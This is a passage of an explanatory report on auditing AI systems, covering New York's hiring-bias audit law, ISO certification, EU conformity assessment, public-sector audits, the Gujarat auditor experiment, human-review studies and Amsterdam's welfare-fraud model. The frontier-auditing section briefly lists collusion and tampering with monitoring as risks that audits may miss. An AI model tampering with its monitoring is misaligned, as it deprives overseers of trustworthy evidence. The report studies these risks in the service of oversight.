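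All 32 companies came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already published an audit. The review therefore covered only employers that had made some effort to comply, and it does not show how many others should have published an audit but hadn't. The 17 violations are potential rather than proven, and one company could account for several.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt note that the law allows the city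 to look for violations on its own initiative. Without looking for them, the department had little basis for saying that violations were not widespread.

The department has an excuse for its weak start. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department lacked expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. It had taken what Mayuga called an "education-first approach".

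Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a briefing for companies, reports that the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy also stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. However, there seem to be no public reports of a fine under Local Law 144, more than three years after enforcement began.

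### The case for the law

Before Local Law 144, applicants and researchers had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written while the city was drafting its rules, praised the law for making employers account for how these systems treat real job seekers. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents it as an example of local government acting where there is no broad national legislation. Both points are fair. Most of the faults in the audits are known only because employers had to publish the audits, and a voluntary scheme would probably have produced fewer and more flattering reports.

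Even a crude calculation can reveal problems that other safeguards miss. An auditor who followed New York's rules and used the CV employer's own data would find the gap between men and women in an afternoon, while recruiters reading one CV at a time could miss it. After the audit, neither the employer nor its directors could claim they didn't know about the gap.

The lack of a pass mark is defensible. A limit of 0.8 would fail some fair tools used on few applicants and pass some unfair ones. Employers near the limit would also have more reason to argue that the law did not cover them. Supporters can also argue that the audit was meant only to supply information, and that discrimination laws would deal with employers' conduct.

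That last argument works only if somebody uses the information. The trained students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and none of the audits explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. An applicant who finds a bad result may have no way to avoid the tool except to look for another job. It is still unknown whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody can compare the tools employers disclose with those they don't.

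### Designing a better audit law

The most useful change would probably be a public register. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep every version online. This would save researchers hundreds of hours and stop employers from replacing old results. A register would not by itself end null compliance, because employers that consider themselves exempt would file nothing. The city could require them to register the tool and state why it is exempt, much as the EU AI Act does for suppliers that claim their system is not high-risk.

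Each summary should also include the employer's own results beside any pooled ones, use the cut-off score that the employer applies, and show how much the missing data could change the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues propose extending the audits to disability, pregnancy and age, which Local Law 144 leaves out. That would be worth doing but harder, since even fewer applicants may want to tell an employer that they are disabled or pregnant.

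Fuller disclosure would give employers with bad results even more reason to hide them. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what they reveal in an audit. A complete safe harbour would go too far, because an employer could publish proof of discrimination and avoid liability to the people it had harmed. Connecticut offers more limited protection. From October 2027, its employers must tell applicants about automated tools but need not audit them. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that courts there may consider tests for bias when judging discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test without guaranteeing that they will win.

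A law could also require action without setting a simple pass mark. For example, it could require an employer to explain the gap in writing and say what it will change if the whole 95% interval lies below 0.8. The sample of 100 men and 100 women would not trigger this duty, but the CV employer's interval of 0.62 to 0.72 would.

The explanation would matter as much as the new ratio, because an employer can also reach 1.00 by making its AI reject more men. An auditor would therefore have to check the selection rates as well as the ratio, and read some of the rejected CVs.

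## Certificates, state audits and the independence of auditors

Under New York City's hiring law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and can withhold an unwelcome result by saying the law doesn't apply. Clients also choose and pay for most outside assurance of AI, including the certificates that companies now advertise. Government auditors work differently, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India has measured how much it can matter who chooses and pays the auditor.

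### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 records a certifier's conclusion that an organisation has a working system for managing its AI, with policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, controls and a routine for correcting mistakes. Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifying management systems of any kind. The process would have six steps for the employer that screens CVs.

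1. Scope: the employer and the certifier agree which departments, sites and activities the certificate will cover.
2. Document review: an audit team reads the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments, the Statement of Applicability and the results of internal audits, and judges whether the employer is ready for the main audit.
3. On-site audit: the team interviews staff, watches them work and inspects records, to see whether the employer does what its documents describe.
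4. Corrective action: the employer must fix any major failure, and the certifier must verify the repair, before a certificate is possible. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan is enough.
5. Decision: people who took no part in the audit decide whether to issue the certificate, which normally lasts three years.
6. Surveillance: the certifier comes back at least once a year to check parts of the system, and audits the whole system again before renewing the certificate.

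The audit team works from samples, and the rulebook requires it to tell the client that this leaves some uncertainty. If the employer uses 12 AI systems and the team picks three at random to examine closely, there is a 75% chance that the CV screener isn't one of them. A good auditor would pick the riskiest systems instead, but would probably start from the employer's own risk ratings.

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. The concern is reasonable, since an auditor who knows factories but not machine learning might accept "our supplier tests for bias" without asking which groups the supplier compared, or on whose data.

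The AI developer Anthropic holds a certificate for its AI management system. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO published the new rules for certifiers, and described it as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It does not certify Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Customers can ask for the scope statement on the certificate to find out which products and teams the system covers.

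### How a certified organisation can run an unfair system

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects people, but it doesn't set acceptable pass rates for men and women. The employer could have a policy, a trained team, a complete log and a yearly management review, and earn its certificate while its AI rejects 39% of suitable women and 14% of suitable men. To avoid confusion, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified organisations to use their certificate in a way that implies that the certifier has approved a product.

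The certificate can still help candidates indirectly. If the employer has set a limit on the gap in wrongful rejections, and the auditors find that the system is still running with a larger gap, they can report that the employer broke its own rule. They can't report this if the employer never set a limit. The certificate is therefore worth more when the employer has set itself demanding, specific targets, but a reader who sees only the certificate can't tell whether it has.

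Certificates also age, since a supplier may update the screener several times between annual visits.

### Which assessments the EU lets providers do themselves

ISO certification is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI. This is a check that a system meets the Act's requirements before the provider sells it or puts it into service. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the check itself.

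| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and most other uses listed in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | The provider, if it fully applies recognised EU standards or specifications; otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

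A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. AKOS says both dates come from the July 2026 amendment. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists conformity assessment among the postponed duties for employment screening.

The supplier of the CV screener would have to check its own quality management system, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Nobody independent has to test a recruitment system before it carries the mark, though an employer could easily assume that someone had.

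Lawmakers presented self-assessment by suppliers as a starting arrangement, because outside certifiers had little experience with AI systems. It has some merit. The supplier knows the product best, a shortage of notified bodies could have kept good products off the market, and authorities can demand the documents later. But the supplier also loses a sale if its product fails the assessment, and authorities can examine only a fraction of the products on the market.

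### Auditors who need no invitation

The Netherlands Court of Audit has a legal mandate to examine the Dutch government, and the bodies it examines can't replace it with a friendlier auditor. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it selected nine algorithms in current use at nine organisations. It looked for algorithms with a large impact on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and included both simple and complex systems from different fields.

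The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors developed one in consultation with many government organisations. The list, published in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), covers ethical as well as technical aspects.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. The court's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), identifies them as a system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and one that checks benefit payments.

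The failures were mostly basic. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what, and the identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. An employer that buys its CV screener from a supplier could easily be in the same position.

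The auditors deliberately chose risky systems, so the three passes out of nine do not show what share of all Dutch government algorithms would pass. A pass means only that the organisation had basic safeguards in place, not that the algorithm's decisions were right. The auditors also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

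The state secretary for digitisation promised to tackle the shortcomings, but the auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying. The auditors could say so publicly, which a hired auditor might hesitate to do, but they could only recommend changes. Two years later, the problem seemed to extend well beyond nine systems. *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (DutchNews, 2024) reports the court's findings that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems, that it had not properly assessed the risks of about half, and that only 5% were in the official register.

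New York is a similar case. The State Comptroller, whose office also criticised how the city enforced its hiring law, audited the city government's own use of AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The auditors examined four agencies, including the police and the education department. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that none had a formal policy for tracking the purposes or outcomes of its AI tools. The police department relied on a federal evaluation of its facial recognition tool, but the auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool needed to be. The buildings department did not know which AI tools its approved facade inspectors used, and said that overseeing them was not its job. City agencies reported 23 algorithmic tools in 2020, of which 16 appeared in the public list.

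The Comptroller made three recommendations in 2023 and followed up on them in a report of 27 August 2026. The city had partially implemented all three, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had set up a steering committee, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and started work on a risk-assessment process. But as of April it had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city still lacked a complete inventory and a formal way for the public to raise concerns. Risk assessments were voluntary or consultative, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report documented a record number of tools. This may well be progress, but the number of tools reported doesn't show how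 many were left out.

Both the Dutch and the New York auditors mostly examined management, as a certifier does. Audits of what a system produces can reach blunter conclusions. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, from the city's own comptroller, concluded that the city's MyCity chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

Legal powers therefore settle who picks the auditor and who may publish the result, but they don't ensure that anyone acts on it. These auditors examine public bodies, so they will rarely audit a private employer.

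### What changed when pollution auditors answered to someone else

Private companies will go on hiring most of their auditors, so it matters whether hiring them differently would produce more honest reports. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 industrial plants that had to submit a yearly pollution audit from a private firm.

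Under the existing system, audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, well below the cost of taking all the required measurements, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them.

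The researchers randomly put about half the plants under new rules and left the others as they were.

| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
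| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To check how truthful auditors were under the old system, the researchers also had colleges repeat readings at some plants still using it, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the repeat readings found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, low enough to be legal but not low enough to look suspicious, while the repeat readings found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were falsely reported as legal.

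Under the new rules, that figure fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better auditors. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut back.

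The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support each other. For example, random assignment does little if a plant can secretly pay the auditor extra, and repeat readings make such a deal riskier. The researchers also have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped.

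### How far the Gujarat result carries over to AI

Certifiers and bias auditors have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, because one who disappoints a client may lose the next contract. The New York auditor that had apparently never failed a tool in public had an obvious commercial appeal. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that the usual remedies of qualifications, licences and limits on repeat business may not be enough if nobody repeats the auditor's work. ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to make certifiers more competent and consistent, but the Gujarat auditors were already competent and reported more accurately as soon as they had reason to.

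Still, no one seems to have run such an experiment on AI auditors, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Two differences affect how well their findings apply to AI auditing.

Pollution has a true level that a second team can measure with the same equipment. An impact ratio is nearly as easy to check, because a second auditor with the same applicant data should get the same number. But two honest certifiers could disagree about whether an employer's AI governance is adequate, so repeat checks would suit New York's bias audits better than ISO certificates.

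Gujarat's regulator also had the power to penalise plants. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Plants therefore had reason to fear a truthful report, which is probably why they polluted less. New York's hiring law does not require changes to a hiring tool, whatever an audit finds, so more truthful audits there might leave the tools as they are.

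In each year of the experiment, about three in ten plants submitted no audit, some because they disputed that the rules covered them. The new system made no statistically significant difference to that share. Similarly, more honest auditors would probably not lead to audits of the New York employers who say the hiring law doesn't cover them.

A city could still copy the scheme for bias audits fairly cheaply. It could charge employers a standard fee, assign auditors at random from a qualified list, and have a second firm recalculate a fifth of the results from the raw data. For the 44 reports researchers had found in New York by late 2024, this would mean about nine recalculations. Even without such a scheme, a low price can be a sign that an auditor skipped some of the work. Having two recruiters re-read 59 rejected CVs takes about ten hours, so an auditor who charges for two hours in total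 has probably not done it.

### How much an auditor needs to see

Independence is of little use to an auditor who can't see anything. The usual terms describe how far into a system the auditor can look:

- Black-box access: the auditor can enter inputs and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some of the internal workings, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
- White-box access: the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights.
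- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets information about how the company built and runs the system, such as training data, source code, logs and internal test results.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for the debate. It argues that an auditor who can only ask a model questions may find failures, but has little basis for saying that there are no others. An auditor with access to the model itself can search for failures much more efficiently, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and look for the cause of a problem. With the developer's documents, the auditor can also judge whether the developer's own tests were any good.

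*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields direct evidence about the system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the case for deeper access, which explains why that minimum is often not enough.

The most important kind of access depends on the claim being audited. An auditor could measure the gap between the CV screener's results for suitable men and suitable women with black-box access to the screener and a few hundred CVs that recruiters have already judged. To learn whether the gap came from the employer's past hiring decisions, the auditor would need the training data. To learn whether recruiters read the rejected CVs, the auditor would need the review log and the mail server, but not the model.

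Auditors of the most advanced models have usually had limited access to them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data or model internals, and seldom got access more than a few weeks before launch. Some faced very low limits on the number of questions they could ask. Providers sometimes changed the model during an evaluation, or declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the test questions.

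### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to appear trustworthy while avoiding real scrutiny. It can be harder to spot than ethics washing because the auditor's report may be entirely true. Brundage and colleagues explain how this happens through "abstraction errors", in which people judge a whole company from an examination of one part.

A company may have its safest product audited and run a riskier one elsewhere. It may also change the settings after the audit, as an employer that uses AI to score CVs would if it raised the pass mark. Parts that work well alone may work badly together. For example, the AI's scores may be reasonable and the recruiters careful, but recruiters who see the scores first may stop disagreeing with them. All of this can happen without bad faith, because auditors tend to examine what is easiest to examine and clients tend to advertise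 whatever the auditors approved.

Critics of audit washing can point to good examples, such as the supplier in New York that said its audit had ensured its features were free of any bias. Nobody knows how common deliberate audit washing is in AI. A narrow audit can also be an honest first step, and it usually reveals more than no audit. Problems arise when a company claims more than the auditor tested, which it can largely avoid by publishing the auditor's scope and exclusions next to the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. An employer that withheld its review log, for example, could then no longer claim that the auditor had found no problems.

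### Grading how much an audit proves

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, meant to help readers judge how far to trust an audit. Their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it would probably miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and takes most company statements on trust | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–600,000 |
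| 2. Moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Monitors the company for years, with full access to models and decisions | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Verifies continuously, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

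In January 2026, they considered the first level achievable and the second within reach by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if serious investment began soon. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At every level, a conclusion should lapse when a change to the system undermines it, whereas an ISO certificate can run for three years.

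The levels cover misuse, security and dangerous behaviour rather than fairness in hiring, but the labels would be useful there too. Readers who saw "Level 1" on a report about the CV review would know that the auditor hadn't checked whether recruiters followed the procedure, which is where that safeguard fails.

Cost is the most obvious objection. Brundage and colleagues accept that small companies might decide not to launch a product, and hope that automation will bring prices down. Even the cheapest level would cost the employer in the CV example $30 for each of its 10,000 yearly applications, so ordinary employers need something much simpler. But a company that spends billions on computing power has little reason to object to paying a million dollars.

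Confidentiality is a better objection, because a leaked model could be copied or misused, and an auditor with several clients might carry secrets from one to another. Other industries manage similar risks. Before a merger, for example, separate "clean teams" examine sensitive records and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An auditor can also read a full report and state publicly whether the company's redactions are reasonable, as METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done. Technical methods that hide the model from the auditor and the test from the company are less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

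The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people assess frontier AI safety full time, and many other experts own shares in the companies. They suggest accrediting auditors, training academics, and letting people who recently worked at the companies advise on narrow technical points but not lead audits. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It could have a second team repeat some of their work. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they would benefit if demand grew, but they are also the people most likely to know how few auditors there are.

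The shortage also makes the Gujarat remedy harder to copy. Random assignment worked there with 42 audit firms, which offered more capacity than the researchers could use. If only three or four firms can audit a frontier developer, each will depend heavily on one or two clients, no matter who assigns the audits. Paying auditors from a common fund would still stop a developer from cutting off an auditor's pay after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and industry levies as possible sources of funding, but recommend none of them yet because so few studies have tested the alternatives. For the third level, however, they require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

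## Tests, live trials and incident records

Most audits examine how an organisation manages its AI, so even an auditor with full legal powers may not learn whether a safeguard protects anyone. A test can check this more directly. For example, an employer that uses AI to screen CVs could give its recruiters some that the AI has wrongly rejected and count how many they reinstate. The employer would still need evidence from real use, because people and systems often behave differently outside a test.

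### How to test a safeguard

The employer first has to define the failure that its review should prevent, specifically enough to count cases of it. "Unfair rejection" is too vague, so the employer could instead count suitable applicants who stay rejected after the review. Two experienced recruiters would first have to judge who is suitable from the CVs, without seeing the AI's decision.

The employer then needs a comparison. It could split its reviewers at random into two groups and give both the same 1,000 CVs that the AI has rejected. One group would see the AI's verdict first, as happens now, while the other would record its own verdict before seeing the AI's. Suppose 90 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, about the same share as among the employer's real rejections. The results below are invented.

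| Arrangement | Suitable applicants rescued, of 90 | Unsuitable applicants let through, of 910 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, with no review | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer sees the AI's verdict first | 4 | 1 |
| Reviewer decides first | 54 | 46 |

The current review is barely better than no review, probably because of the order of the steps. The last column is needed because a reviewer who overturned every rejection would be useless but would still rescue all 90 suitable applicants.

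As with any indicator, the employer should set the pass mark before seeing the figures. If it had required the review to rescue at least half of the suitable applicants, the new arrangement would pass with 60%, but only just, because the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If it had required the same for men and women separately, it would need a larger test, because only about 25 of the 90 would be men and the margin of error for them would be about 19 percentage points either way.

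The test also has to resemble real work. If half the CVs came from suitable applicants, reviewers would soon expect mistakes and look harder than they normally do. If they normally have 90 seconds per CV, a test that allows five minutes shows what the review could achieve with more staff, not what it achieves now.

The employer should repeat the test when the supplier updates the AI, or when the employer starts hiring for different jobs or changes how much time reviewers have.

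### Do people correct biased advice?

Human review is a very common safeguard in hiring. A survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues) found that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. Researchers had documented racial and other biases in language models, but they knew less about how biased recommendations affect the people who make the decisions (University of Washington, 2025).

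Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant chose candidates for up to four of 16 jobs, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, they had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview. Two were White and qualified, and two were equally qualified and either Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified, included to check that participants were paying attention. Names and memberships of student or cultural associations signalled each candidate's race.

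Participants first chose candidates without AI advice. They then saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI and based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs. The bias matched common American stereotypes about race and status for some participants and contradicted those stereotypes for others. The table gives the results for the high-status jobs. Participants "favoured" White candidates when they picked two White candidates and one other.

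| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants copied the AI so closely that their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. With severe bias, they resisted a little, by about ten percentage points. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. The AI's advice could strongly affect even participants who thought it was poor.

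Taking a test of unconscious bias before choosing candidates seemed to help somewhat, shifting choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the shift appeared across the whole experiment rather than specifically when the AI was biased. The result justifies another study before the employer decides whether to buy the training.

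The experiment's design made it easy for the AI to sway participants. They could pick only three of the four serious candidates, so they had to favour one group, and because the four were equally good, they could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment therefore shows that people don't resist biased advice when candidates are close, but not that they would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. Each participant also saw too few sets of recommendations to notice a pattern, though recruiters who read one CV at a time may miss it too.

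Most participants were not professional recruiters, and participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials (the researchers excluded these trials). Professionals might pay more attention. But previous hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis, and recruiters with hundreds of CVs to review may be more tempted to agree with the AI. Earlier studies of whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias have had mixed results, so this experiment's figures are not reliable estimates for any particular employer.

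### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that few lawmakers had checked this assumption.

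An organisation can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "confirm". Giving people real discretion does not reliably help either. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, they often do so to detain people whom the tool would have released, and they are harsher when the defendant is Black.

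The documents that call for meaningful oversight mostly specify reviewers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information. Green doubts that any of these is enough. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces excessive trust in machines but does not eliminate it. Organisations also usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

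This evidence is relevant to the employer's figure of 40 overturned rejections. If people often overturn the wrong decisions, a higher number could mean a worse result, although some official guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign that a review is meaningful. The employer would need to know whether those 40 applicants were suitable.

Green also claims that weak oversight does harm by making flawed systems acceptable. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing provided they exercised discretion, which did not make the score more accurate. Oversight also shifts blame. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, who had chosen neither the software nor the policy of using it.

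Whether a weak review is worse than none depends on what the organisation would do without it. If the CV employer would use the AI anyway, the review at least saves a few applicants from rejection. If managers, lawyers or regulators accept the AI only because a person checks every rejection, the review allows the AI to be used, and about 650 suitable people a year stay rejected as a result. The second situation is probably common, because organisations often mention human review when someone questions a system. Green shows that policymakers rely on this reassurance, but does not measure how many systems they would have refused without it.

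Green would keep oversight but require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before starting. These demanding requirements apply to governments, which owe the public more explanation than private employers do, but the requirement for evidence could apply to anyone. An employer that cites human review as its safeguard could publish the results of a test like the one above.

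### When human review helps

In other cases, reviewers did catch mistakes. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. An evaluation that Green cites found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Two differences from CV screening may explain this. Staff have information about a family that the score leaves out, and they have strong reason to look closely because a mistake in either direction can do terrible harm.

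Experiments also suggest that people use an algorithm's advice better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. The last row of the employer's invented test uses this method, called a cognitive forcing function. It takes more time because reviewers can no longer skim for reasons to agree. To limit the extra time, the employer could use the method on a random share of rejections and compare the results with those of the ordinary review.

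These findings conflict with Green's evidence less than they seem to, because much of the research Green cites is about people who already know the algorithm's answer when they start considering a case. Review seems more promising when reviewers have independent information and enough time, and form their own view before they see the algorithm's answer. Few studies have tested these conditions in workplaces over several months, and it is not known how quickly the benefit would fade.

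### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to build a fair system when it developed Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers already selected them by hand, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city hoped the model would help it investigate fewer people and find more real problems.

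Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the safeguards in the city's welfare AI project. Developers chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

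The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists assessments of privacy and human rights. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

A council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to use fewer variables, then withdrew its cooperation and asked the city to stop the experiment. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

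### One model, four measures of fairness

The city had to decide what a fair result would be. Journalists obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share did the model flag? | 35% | 53% |
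| What share did it flag wrongly? | 14% | 18% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 26% | 44% |
| Of those it flagged, what share had nothing to investigate? | 40% | 33% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. These measures conflict, as in the hiring example, when the share of faulty applications differs between the groups. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city was open about this choice, which was defensible.

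Officials tested the model on about a year of past applications, without consequences for the applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made real errors, and more weight to cases in which such people had done nothing wrong. After this, wrongful flags were almost equal for Western and non-Western nationals. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the correction also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for.

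### What the live pilot showed

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

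Part of this was probably a calibration error. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on those cases would tend to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports think the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, but find the reversed bias harder to explain.

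Chance may have contributed to the gap. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and about 18% of the women, a rate 22% higher, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance alone would produce the same relative gap or a larger one only about one time in 200. A city that wants to detect differences of this size has to calculate beforehand how many applications it needs.

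The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but admitted the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot, and later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

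All the earlier evidence, including the impact assessments, the approvals and a successful bias test, had supported a launch. A few months of real use in the pilot contradicted it, and the city stopped. The lesson for the CV employer is to run a new version of its AI silently beside the old one, and then on a limited number of real applicants, before relying on a good test result.

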